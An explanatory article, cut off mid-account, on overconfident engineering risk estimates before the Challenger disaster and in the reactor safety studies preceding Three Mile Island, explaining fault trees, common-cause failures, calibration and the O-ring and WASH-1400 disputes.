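# Overconfident engineering risk estimates before major disasters

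## What a disaster probability is and what an accident says about it

Before several of the best-known technological disasters of the past half century, engineers, managers or regulators had judged such an event very unlikely. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger broke apart on the 25th shuttle flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. There are similar doubts about the safety studies that preceded the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the plans for the oil well that blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, and the loss forecasts of large banks. AI developers now publish assessments of the catastrophic risks from their own systems, and readers must decide how far to trust a reassuring judgment about an event that has never happened.

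An estimate of "1 in 100,000 per flight" can mean two things, and how wrong it was depends on which is meant. It can be a frequency, the share of a very long series of flights that would end in a loss. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Challenger inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The estimate can also be a degree of belief, how confident an informed person is of a safe return. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that frequencies suit components that engineers can test repeatedly, but in practice cannot provide a probability for a rare or unique event. Nobody was ever going to fly the shuttle 100,000 times. A disaster probability is therefore nearly always inferred from other information, and most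 of the argument is about that information.

### Counting, judging and calculating

The simplest way to estimate a disaster's probability is to count failures in similar cases. For the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, a range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, because the count included the first flights of new rockets, and he allowed that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The same record therefore supports estimates that differ by at least a factor of four, depending on which flights count as similar. NASA officials rejected the comparison altogether, arguing that those rockets had carried no people. Counting only the shuttle's own flights would have avoided that dispute, but 24 successes in a row put only a loose upper bound on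 the risk.

The quickest way to estimate a probability is by judgment, where someone who knows the system names a figure. Judgment also enters the other methods when someone chooses the comparison class or guesses at what the test data don't cover.

The third basis is a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation that lists the ways an accident could happen and combines the probabilities of their steps. Boyer (2018), in an overview of NASA's practice, writes that it must determine what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The main tools are the event tree, which works forward from a first fault to its possible outcomes, and the fault tree, which works back from a failure to its possible causes.

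An invented example shows how event trees and fault trees work. Pressure in a chemical tank surges about once a year. A relief valve should then open, and if it stays shut, an automatic switch should cut off the supply. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. The event tree starts with the surge and branches at each safeguard, and only the path through both failures ends in a burst tank. The fault tree starts with the burst and works back to its causes. The tank bursts only if both the valve and the switch fail, so an "AND gate" joins the two failures. Under the valve failure, an "OR gate" might join a stuck spring and a blocked inlet, either of which is enough to cause it. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add at an OR gate. Here 1/100 times 1/100 gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a burst per surge, or about one burst in 10,000 years.

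That multiplication is only valid if the two failures have nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that one crew services both safeguards on the same afternoon, and that a tenth of the failures of each come from a servicing mistake that disables both. With *p* for the failure probability of one safeguard and *β* for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081,

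or about 1 in 1,000. The risk has gone up nearly elevenfold, although neither safeguard has become any less reliable on its own. Nor would a third safeguard of the same kind help much, if the same crew serviced it. It would shrink the second term to almost nothing and leave the first where it was.

This is a common-cause failure: one event disables several safeguards that the analyst had counted as independent. In its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives the example of bad fuel oil that stops two emergency diesel generators. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) contains a more extreme example than the tank. Three components that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would all fail together 1 time in a billion if they were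 independent. If 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables all three, the figure is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Very small numbers in a risk assessment usually come from multiplying larger ones, so they are the most exposed to error when analysts wrongly assume independence.

### How an estimate goes wrong

The tank's tree has another weakness, which adjusting *β* would not reveal. Any scenario left out of the tree adds nothing to the calculated total. Suppose the wall is corroding and will give way at ordinary pressure about once in 500 years. The true rate of bursts is then about one in 325 years, and most bursts come from corrosion, which is not in the tree.

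Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. They add that analysts generally leave out human errors in which an operator does something wrong, rather than failing to do something right, because nobody can bound the list of wrong things a person might do. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes about the first large reactor risk study in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. He says fault trees gave realistic odds of a meltdown only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important sequences of an accident that had never occurred.

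Analysts leave some hazards out deliberately and say so. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, lists its exclusions, which include spacewalks, payload hazards and most ground operations, so its total is not the whole risk of a mission. Omissions that nobody has thought of are more troublesome, because the error range printed beside the result does not cover them either. That range mostly reflects doubt about the inputs, such as how often a valve sticks. The NRC glossary calls uncertainty about what the model leaves out "completeness uncertainty" and treats it as something analysts cannot quantify.

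Leaving out a way the system can fail can only lower the estimated probability of disaster. But analysts often choose pessimistic inputs where they are unsure, which raises the estimate and can offset the omissions. Which effect is larger in practice is an empirical question.

An estimate can be bad in several ways. The model may have the wrong structure, because it treats linked failures as independent or omits a scenario. The structure may also be sound but contain a wrong input. If each of the tank's safeguards fails 1 time in 20, the independent calculation should have given 1 in 400, so a fivefold error in the inputs became a 25-fold error in the answer. The shuttle assessment provides a real example of an input problem. When Hamlin and colleagues rechecked their data, they found no good support for the failure probabilities behind one scenario, a cracked turbine wheel in a power unit.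 With new values, this scenario, which had not ranked before, came ninth among the risks to the vehicle, at about 1 in 6,600 per mission. They thought the new figure was too high because it did not account for inspections.

The other two faults lie outside the calculation. Sometimes no one calculates the risk at all. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so unacceptably low that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after Challenger. It relied instead on qualitative methods, which list what can fail without adding up the risk. At other times, the people in charge set aside a sound number. NASA officials did this with the count of rocket failures, which was rough but proved far more accurate than their own figure.

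These faults call for different remedies. Better fault trees would not help an organization that disregards the ones it has. Even a calculation with no internal errors can mislead. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability is the probability of the event given that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound.

### Calibration, and what one loss can show

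The usual standard for judging stated probabilities is calibration, or how closely they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, rain should fall on about ten of them. Overconfidence means stating probabilities or ranges with more certainty than the record supports. An overconfident disaster estimate is typically a probability too close to zero or a range too narrow to contain what happened.

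Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, which makes it awkward to apply to rare events. Analysts can get around this by pooling forecasts. Suppose regulators rate a hundred plants at 1 accident in 10,000 years each and watch them for ten years. They should expect 0.1 accidents in total. Five accidents would be fifty times the expected number, too many to plausibly attribute to luck. No accidents would be much weaker evidence about the rating, because a true rate five times the stated one would still produce that result about 60 percent of the time.

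With only one system and one accident, we can't pool results, but we can still treat the managers' and engineers' figures for the shuttle as rival hypotheses and compare how probable the observed loss was under each. If the chance of a loss is *p* on every flight, the chance of at least one loss within 25 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
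|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 22 percent |
| 1 in 25 | 64 percent |

The loss was nearly 900 times more probable on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 than on the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Using the exact record, 24 safe flights and then a loss, the ratio is a little under 800. This is strong evidence against the managers' figure but much weaker evidence for the engineers'. Compared with 1 in 100, a risk of 1 in 25 would have made the loss about three times more probable, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 would have made it only nine times less probable. One accident can nearly rule out a very low estimate while leaving a wide range of higher ones plausible. The calculation also assumes that every flight carried the same risk, which cannot be quite right because the hardware and launch weather varied.

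The ratio of 900 to 1 multiplies whatever odds a person held beforehand, so it is not itself the odds in the engineers' favor. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible should now favor the engineers' figure by about 900 to 1, while someone who had thought the managers' figure a thousand times more credible should now find the two about equally credible. The right starting odds depend on how each side arrived at its number, and the loss alone gives no information about that.

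It is also hard to generalize from disasters to engineers as a whole, because investigators examine estimates after disasters, while hardly anyone reviews a low estimate that was followed by decades without an accident. If a thousand plants are each correctly rated at 1 accident in 1,000 years, the chance that at least one of them has an accident in a given year is 63 percent. Investigators would then find a low estimate followed by a catastrophe, even though the estimate was correct. Even at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, a thousand separate programs of 25 flights each would have a 22 percent chance of at least one loss among them.

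This selection problem does not affect the shuttle comparison, since both hypotheses concern the same 25 flights. But it undermines any inference from a list of famous disasters that low estimates are usually wrong, because such a list does not show how many low estimates were made. The list would look much the same whether one low estimate in ten or one in a thousand were badly mistaken, and that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the next one.

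Accident inquiries can establish how a particular estimate was produced and who relied on it, but only comparisons of predicted and observed rates over many reactors, flights or trading days also include the periods when nothing went wrong. Experiments can isolate errors of judgment, though under simpler conditions than those in a working plant. Studies of organizations can trace how a low estimate stays in use despite contrary evidence, and theory sets limits on how small a probability testing or argument could support.

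## Challenger: what the inquiry found about the failure estimates

NASA had to quantify the shuttle's chance of failure mainly because two planned flights were to carry plutonium-powered spacecraft bound for other planets, and an explosion during ascent could have scattered the plutonium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, the White House decided whether such launches went ahead, using accident odds from the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, whose members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon.

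According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, analysts made three risk studies of the shuttle before the accident. The first started from a record showing that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA then set that record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". The Air Force objected that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently because their sponsor told them to. It put the boosters' failure rate nearer 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes these details from a magazine article based on interviews, so they deserve less weight than the testimony and documents the inquiry collected.

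*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes two early estimates of the chance of losing a crew to Wiggins, who put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and Weatherwax, who put it at 1 in 35. Wiggins's range matches the assumption in Jones's first study, so it probably comes from that study.

The claim that NASA supplied the answer is better supported. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) write in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that the agency required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. Early studies that relied on this figure estimated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at one in several thousand, which was still more than ten times management's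 figure for the whole shuttle.

The nuclear safety panel had refused to accept NASA's figure on trust. Its risk analysts studied 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches, and the panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. The dispute was still unresolved when Challenger flew. One of the panel's chairmen told two House subcommittees in March 1986 that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure. Feynman thought that even 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the solid rockets of the time. He also pointed out that the shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk per flight. His estimate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket therefore becomes 1 in 25 for the pair.

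### A design objective

NASA explained why it rejected the rocket record in a February 1985 document that supplied shuttle data for the plutonium missions. Because the shuttle carried people, NASA wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also described the difference between crewed and uncrewed programs as "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment".

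NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, testified at the House hearing that the agency had used engineering judgment to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses, and had built the boosters to that level. By his account, the number began as a target. Officials then quoted it as though building the boosters to that target showed that they had met it.

NASA's distrust of risk calculations, which went back to Apollo, had some basis. According to Jones, the estimate that put the agency off gave less than a 5 percent chance of success. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them home. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the Apollo analysts had entered a deliberately cautious failure rate for each subsystem, and the caution compounded when they combined the rates. This was a good argument against those calculations, but it didn't support the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

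Feynman found a similar spread of opinion about the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines, and he worked out his own estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, on test stands and in flight, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 engine-missions, and one surprise in that time is a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

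Having three engines would triple the risk, but the shuttle could contain some failures and could abort on two engines. Feynman let these corrections roughly cancel and concluded that the mission's risk from unknown faults alone could not be put below 1 in 500. Known but unsolved faults added to that risk. His estimate was lenient because it assumed a sixfold improvement on the recent failure rate of about 1 in 83, based on three failures in the most recent 125,000 seconds.

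| Who | A booster | The main engines | The whole shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engines' maker | | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | | 1 in 300 | |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | | 1 or 2 in 100 | |
| Nuclear safety panel | 1 in 1,000 | | |
| Range safety officer's count | 1 in 25 | | |
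| Wiggins | | | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax | | | 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reported them | | | about 1 in 100 |
| Feynman | 1 in 50, perhaps below 1 in 100 | at least 1 in 500 | about 1 in 100 |

Adding up the risks would not have produced the figures in the top row. If the boosters and the engines each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, their combined risk is already 2 in 100,000, without counting the heat shield or the landing. The three figures come from different occasions, and rounding could hide a factor of two. Still, because the number is the same for each part and for the whole, it looks much more like a convention than a calculated result.

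The table also shows that some engineers were overconfident, not just managers. The engineers at Rocketdyne were more than 30 times as optimistic about their engines as those at Marshall. Feynman gives no method behind the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 either, so it was apparently a judgment too. It was a far better one, but it may still have been too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues report that a later NASA model put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

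### The "safety factor of three"

The reasoning about the joint that failed is better documented than the overall failure estimate. Each booster was built in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers expected ignition pressure to tighten the joints, but in 1977 the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, tested a casing with pressurized water and found that the joint opened. The presidential commission on the accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* that a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Marshall's management did not accept until 1982 that the second ring could not serve as a backup once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure.

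The O-rings were not designed to touch hot gas. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inch, and no one raised the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. The Commission found that as tests and flights produced more damage, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they called acceptable.

Before Challenger's last flight, officials had to explain why damage on an earlier flight, 51-C, should not prevent a launch. Hot gas had eroded an O-ring to one third of its radius. In a separate experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it held until the cut was one full radius deep. This was three times the depth of the erosion, so officials called it "a safety factor of three".

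Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of three design it to withstand three times its expected load, with no damage at the expected load. The extra strength allows for overloaded trucks and flawed steel. Feynman drew a comparison with a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the design has failed to do what its engineers said it would.

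The O-ring ratio compared the most recent damage with the damage that would be fatal. It would have been reassuring only if there were a reason the next erosion could not be much deeper than the last, but nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not. A ring had already eroded more deeply in 1981, losing 0.053 inch. If the rings were a quarter of an inch thick, that was roughly two fifths of the radius, so by the officials' own arithmetic the ratio had been nearer two and a half. The ratio also ignored the possibility that gas could blow past a ring that had barely eroded.

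Officials believed they had such a reason in a mathematical model of the erosion. It treated the hot gas as a jet striking the rubber and calculated the heat where the jet hit, which Feynman considered reasonable physics. The next step was a curve fitted to data on a similar material:

*erosion* = *k* × *heat*⁰·⁵⁸

The modelers chose the exponent that fitted best, then adjusted other constants until the result matched the observed erosion of a third of the radius. This match does not test the model, because they could have tuned the constants to match some other depth.

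Feynman wrote of the formula, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" By the formula, erosion would triple only if the heat rose by a factor of 3 to the power 1/0.58, or about 6.6. But the data points used to fit the curve ranged from half to twice the erosion it predicted, so a joint predicted to lose one third of a radius could lose two thirds with no change in the jet. Erosion would then need to grow only by half to reach the fatal depth, which by the same formula takes a doubling of the heat. The strength of the jet was itself unpredictable, because it depended on chance holes in the putty packed into the joint.

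In a lecture at Caltech, Feynman (1987) described a page of recommendations on the seals from NASA's paperwork. It first called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" and urged a fix as soon as possible, but further down it stated that analysis of existing data showed it was safe to go on flying. Feynman asked what analysis that was and learned that it was the computer model of the burning rubber.

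To find out whether the booster joint was a special case, Feynman also examined two systems that had worked on the day of the accident. He found the same gradual loosening of standards in the main engines. The original rule allowed turbine blades to run for a given time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. When blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that time. It defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run 3,800 seconds without cracking, although two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

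Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards in the flight software. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would and treated any error found in verification as very serious. The slipping standards therefore went beyond one joint but did not extend to all of NASA's engineering. Feynman made no such study of the orbiter or the external tank, the two parts involved when foam from the tank struck Columbia's wing in 2003.

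### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site would drop well below freezing overnight. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Robert Ebeling, who called the engineers together, later told investigators that "we were way below our data base". The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the two conference calls that followed.

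On the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol explained its worry about cold O-rings and said it thought NASA should delay the launch. Two Marshall managers on the line gave different accounts of the call. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought the program's senior managers should know. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager, heard questions that needed looking into. He confirmed to the Commission that he had made the decision not to take the matter higher.

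When the second call began at about 8:45 p.m., the participants had Thiokol's charts and its written recommendation against launching below 53°F. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold was damaging the seals. Thiokol then went off the line to confer privately, and its managers reversed the recommendation while the engineers continued to object. In its final fax, the company called the temperature data inconclusive but conceded that colder rings would be harder and would take longer to seat. The officials who made the launch decision did not learn of the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

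Much of the argument had depended on one small graph, which Cherry reproduces in *Challenger*. It plots the number of damaged O-rings against joint temperature for the seven flights on which rings had suffered "thermal distress", defined in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* as erosion, gas blowing past the ring or excessive heating. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, but the warmest of the seven had two and those between had fewer. The points therefore made a rough U, and the participants concluded that the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

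Their central mistake was to leave out every flight without damage because they thought those flights had nothing to contribute. A graph of only the damaged flights can show how bad the damage was, but not how often it happened at each temperature. That depends equally on the undamaged flights, which were clustered at warmer temperatures. Even the misleading U shape rested on little evidence, and Cherry wonders whether anyone would have seen it if the warmest damaged flight had one damaged ring instead of two.

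Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a reanalysis in 1989 that used all 23 earlier launches with data. Their method, logistic regression, suits outcomes that either happen or do not. If *p* is the chance that a ring suffers damage at temperature *t*, the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*,

and the analyst finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the record. The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1 however cold it gets, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes likelier as the temperature falls. They fitted the model in two ways, once to the number of rings damaged on each flight and once to whether any ring was damaged at all. Both gave strong evidence of a temperature effect.

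A damaged O-ring does not necessarily destroy a shuttle, so a probabilistic risk assessment also covered the further steps to a catastrophic leak. The estimated chance of such a failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

The 13 percent estimate is less certain than it looks. It is for a temperature 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the statisticians chose their question after the accident had pointed to it. Hindsight cannot fully explain the result, though, because Boisjoly had named temperature as the cause the night before the accident, using data from the same flights. The 2 percent estimate for a mild 60°F day needs no such extrapolation, and it is 2,000 times management's figure of 1 in 100,000 even though it covers only the booster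 joints.

Even with a 13 percent chance of failure, a launch that cold would probably have succeeded. By its reasoning, NASA would then have treated the safe return as evidence that the O-rings could withstand the cold.

### Who relied on 1 in 100,000

The decision to launch Challenger did not depend on the famous failure estimate. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an outside audit of NASA's risk methods requested by the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had not used probabilistic risk assessment to directly support decisions about the shuttle. NASA instead used a qualitative system in which any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle needed a waiver before it could fly, with a written rationale for keeping it. The audit committee thought these rationales served to justify the existing design, and it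 saw little effort to find ways of removing the hazard.

After a backup O-ring eroded in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. The program's two most senior managers did not know that the constraint existed. NASA also had no running risk estimate to raise with each new case of erosion.

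Only people outside the launch decision had a use for the estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA used it to support its side of the argument over plutonium. Feynman thought it also misled the public by encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One such citizen, the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, was among the seven who died.

It is harder to establish whether the managers believed the estimate. Feynman offered two explanations, that they wanted to protect their funding or that they were sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers, and he did not choose between them. The Commission blamed poor communication and judged it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a decision that fully informed officials never faced. According to Jones, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reexamined the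 evidence and concluded that the officials had made mistakes within their own rules and were not guilty of misconduct. Documents and testimony can establish what people wrote and whom they told, but they are weaker evidence of what people privately believed, because witnesses speaking after seven deaths had strong reasons to be careful.

The audit's findings about what NASA could have known were better supported. The agency had a great deal of flight and test data but few statisticians, and it did not routinely use even simple trend analysis, which tracks whether a fault is getting worse over time. The committee, of which Hoadley was a member, urged NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment as early as possible, but warned that the numbers should inform engineers' judgment, not replace it. It particularly recommended Bayesian methods, which combine test results, partial failures and expert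 opinion into one estimate and so can be used before a disaster has occurred. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a Bayesian analysis, based only on near misses from flights before Challenger, which showed that the data already available could have supported a much higher estimate of the chance of failure.

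## What reactor safety studies left out: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

While NASA was avoiding any calculation of the shuttle's overall risk, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, paid for the most ambitious probabilistic risk assessment yet attempted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. Accidents later destroyed reactor cores at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Safety studies had left out scenarios that contributed to these accidents, analysts had underestimated the likelihood of one hazard, and nobody had acted on warnings in time.

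### A calculation meant to reassure

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the Reactor Safety Study to an earlier study that had embarrassed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The earlier study, from 1957, estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at about 1 in a million for each year a reactor operated. It did not publish a mid-1960s update, which raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger.

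Attempts to calculate the probability of a major accident had not produced a reliable figure. One contractor, using the limited operating data available, could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another method, which combined judgment with failure data, gave figures between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. Estimates for emergency shutdown systems were also disputed. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which shutdown failed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, although a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the estimate "nonsense".

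By 1972 the AEC was losing authority in the courts and in Congress, and some of its leaders hoped that a new study would supersede the old one. They hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, he gave the commissioners a rough figure of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times the one-in-a-million figure that officials had long associated with meltdowns. Wellock writes that this surprised even Rasmussen. The sponsors' hopes affected how they presented the study but evidently did not determine this number.

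### How the team reached 1 in 20,000

About 60 people worked on the study over three years. They modeled two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to 100 reactors. Surry has a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and Peach Bottom has a boiling-water reactor. Both types need cooling long after shutdown because radioactive fission products keep giving off heat.

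Rasmussen's team had planned to rely on fault trees, but found them poorly suited to accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. It therefore used event trees to lay out the sequences, about 1,000 of which ended in a melted core, and fault trees to estimate the chance of failure at each branch. One sequence at Surry began with a loss of outside electricity, which happened about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and operators would fail to restore outside power within about an hour 2 times in 10. The product is

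0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006,

or about 1 in 170,000 per year. The middle number already allows for a shared weakness. With outside power available, the backup would have failed only 0.4 times in 10,000. Much of the difference arose because two reactors at the site shared an emergency diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time.

The accident sequences added up to about 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Analysts now call such a figure a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that overheat and damage the fuel. Small leaks, through holes half an inch to two inches across, contributed the most at Surry, at about 1 in 50,000 per year. Safety rules had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which contributed far less.

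The weakest estimates were for common-cause failures. To estimate the risk from earthquakes, the team assumed that a strong shock would disable a given safety system 1 time in 1,000 and that a core melt required two systems to fail. The chance of both failing would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always occurred together. With little evidence to choose between these extremes, the team took their geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000. That was a reasonable compromise, but the true value could have been 30 times higher or lower.

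The team relied on judgment alone for some hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) acknowledges that the draft had considered large electrical fires only qualitatively. After a fire damaged control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, the team estimated that such fires added about 20 percent to the risk of a core melt, which it regarded as too small to change its conclusions. It treated tidal waves even more briefly, reasoning that the risk was negligible because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves that could be expected.

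The executive summary made the results look more certain than they were. It put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion for someone living near a plant, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident, although the reactor figure came from a model and the car figure from recorded deaths. It also found that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people, roughly once in a million years. As a footnote explained, the reactor figures covered only deaths soon after an accident. The worst accident was estimated to cause 3,300 of these early deaths. The main report estimated that the same accident could also cause 1,500 cancer deaths a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years afterward, which would add 45,000 deaths if that rate lasted 30 years.

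### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall's complaints about the summary led the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, to appoint a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and called the study a substantial advance, but judged its error bounds "greatly understated". The study had allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, or a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. The panel thought these bounds should be wider but didn't say how wide.

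The panel also declined to say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions. The study had treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed accident sequences. On the other hand, it did not account for the way operators improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. One statistical step, which moved a tenth of the probability in each class of accident to its neighbors, artificially raised the risk, but the panel still called it "plain wrong." In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

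Understating the uncertainty can matter even if the central estimate is sound. The study gave medians, so the true rate was as likely to be above the stated figure as below it. For the skewed "lognormal" distribution that the team used, the mean is higher:

mean = median × e^(*σ*²/2), with *σ* = ln(*F*)/1.645,

where *F* is the factor of error on either side of a 90 percent range. If *F* is 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If *F* were 30, it would be 8.5 times the median, and a median of 1 in 20,000 would go with a mean of about 1 in 2,400. The factor of 30 is only an illustration, but anyone who wants to know how many accidents to expect needs the mean.

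The panel disagreed about omitted scenarios. Some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others argued that operating experience would probably have revealed any large omission by then, so the missing sequences could raise the total by only a small factor. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the panel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, had done its own reviews and was more favorable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* contends that the results were at most four times too optimistic and probably quite pessimistic.

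In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the panel's findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In 1975 it had called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". The commission still supported wider use of the method, for example to compare the importance of accident sequences, but told its staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

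Another complaint from Lewis and colleagues, which turned out to be more urgent, was that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave enough priority to small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down). The study had identified all three as important sources of risk.

### Three Mile Island

Before Three Mile Island, American regulators considered a severe core melt too unlikely to need analysis in a plant's environmental review. According to Wellock, the Atomic Energy Commission had put the probability of the worst class of accident at about 1 in 100 million, and other agencies had pressed it to justify that estimate.

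Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed on both of their supply lines, and no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

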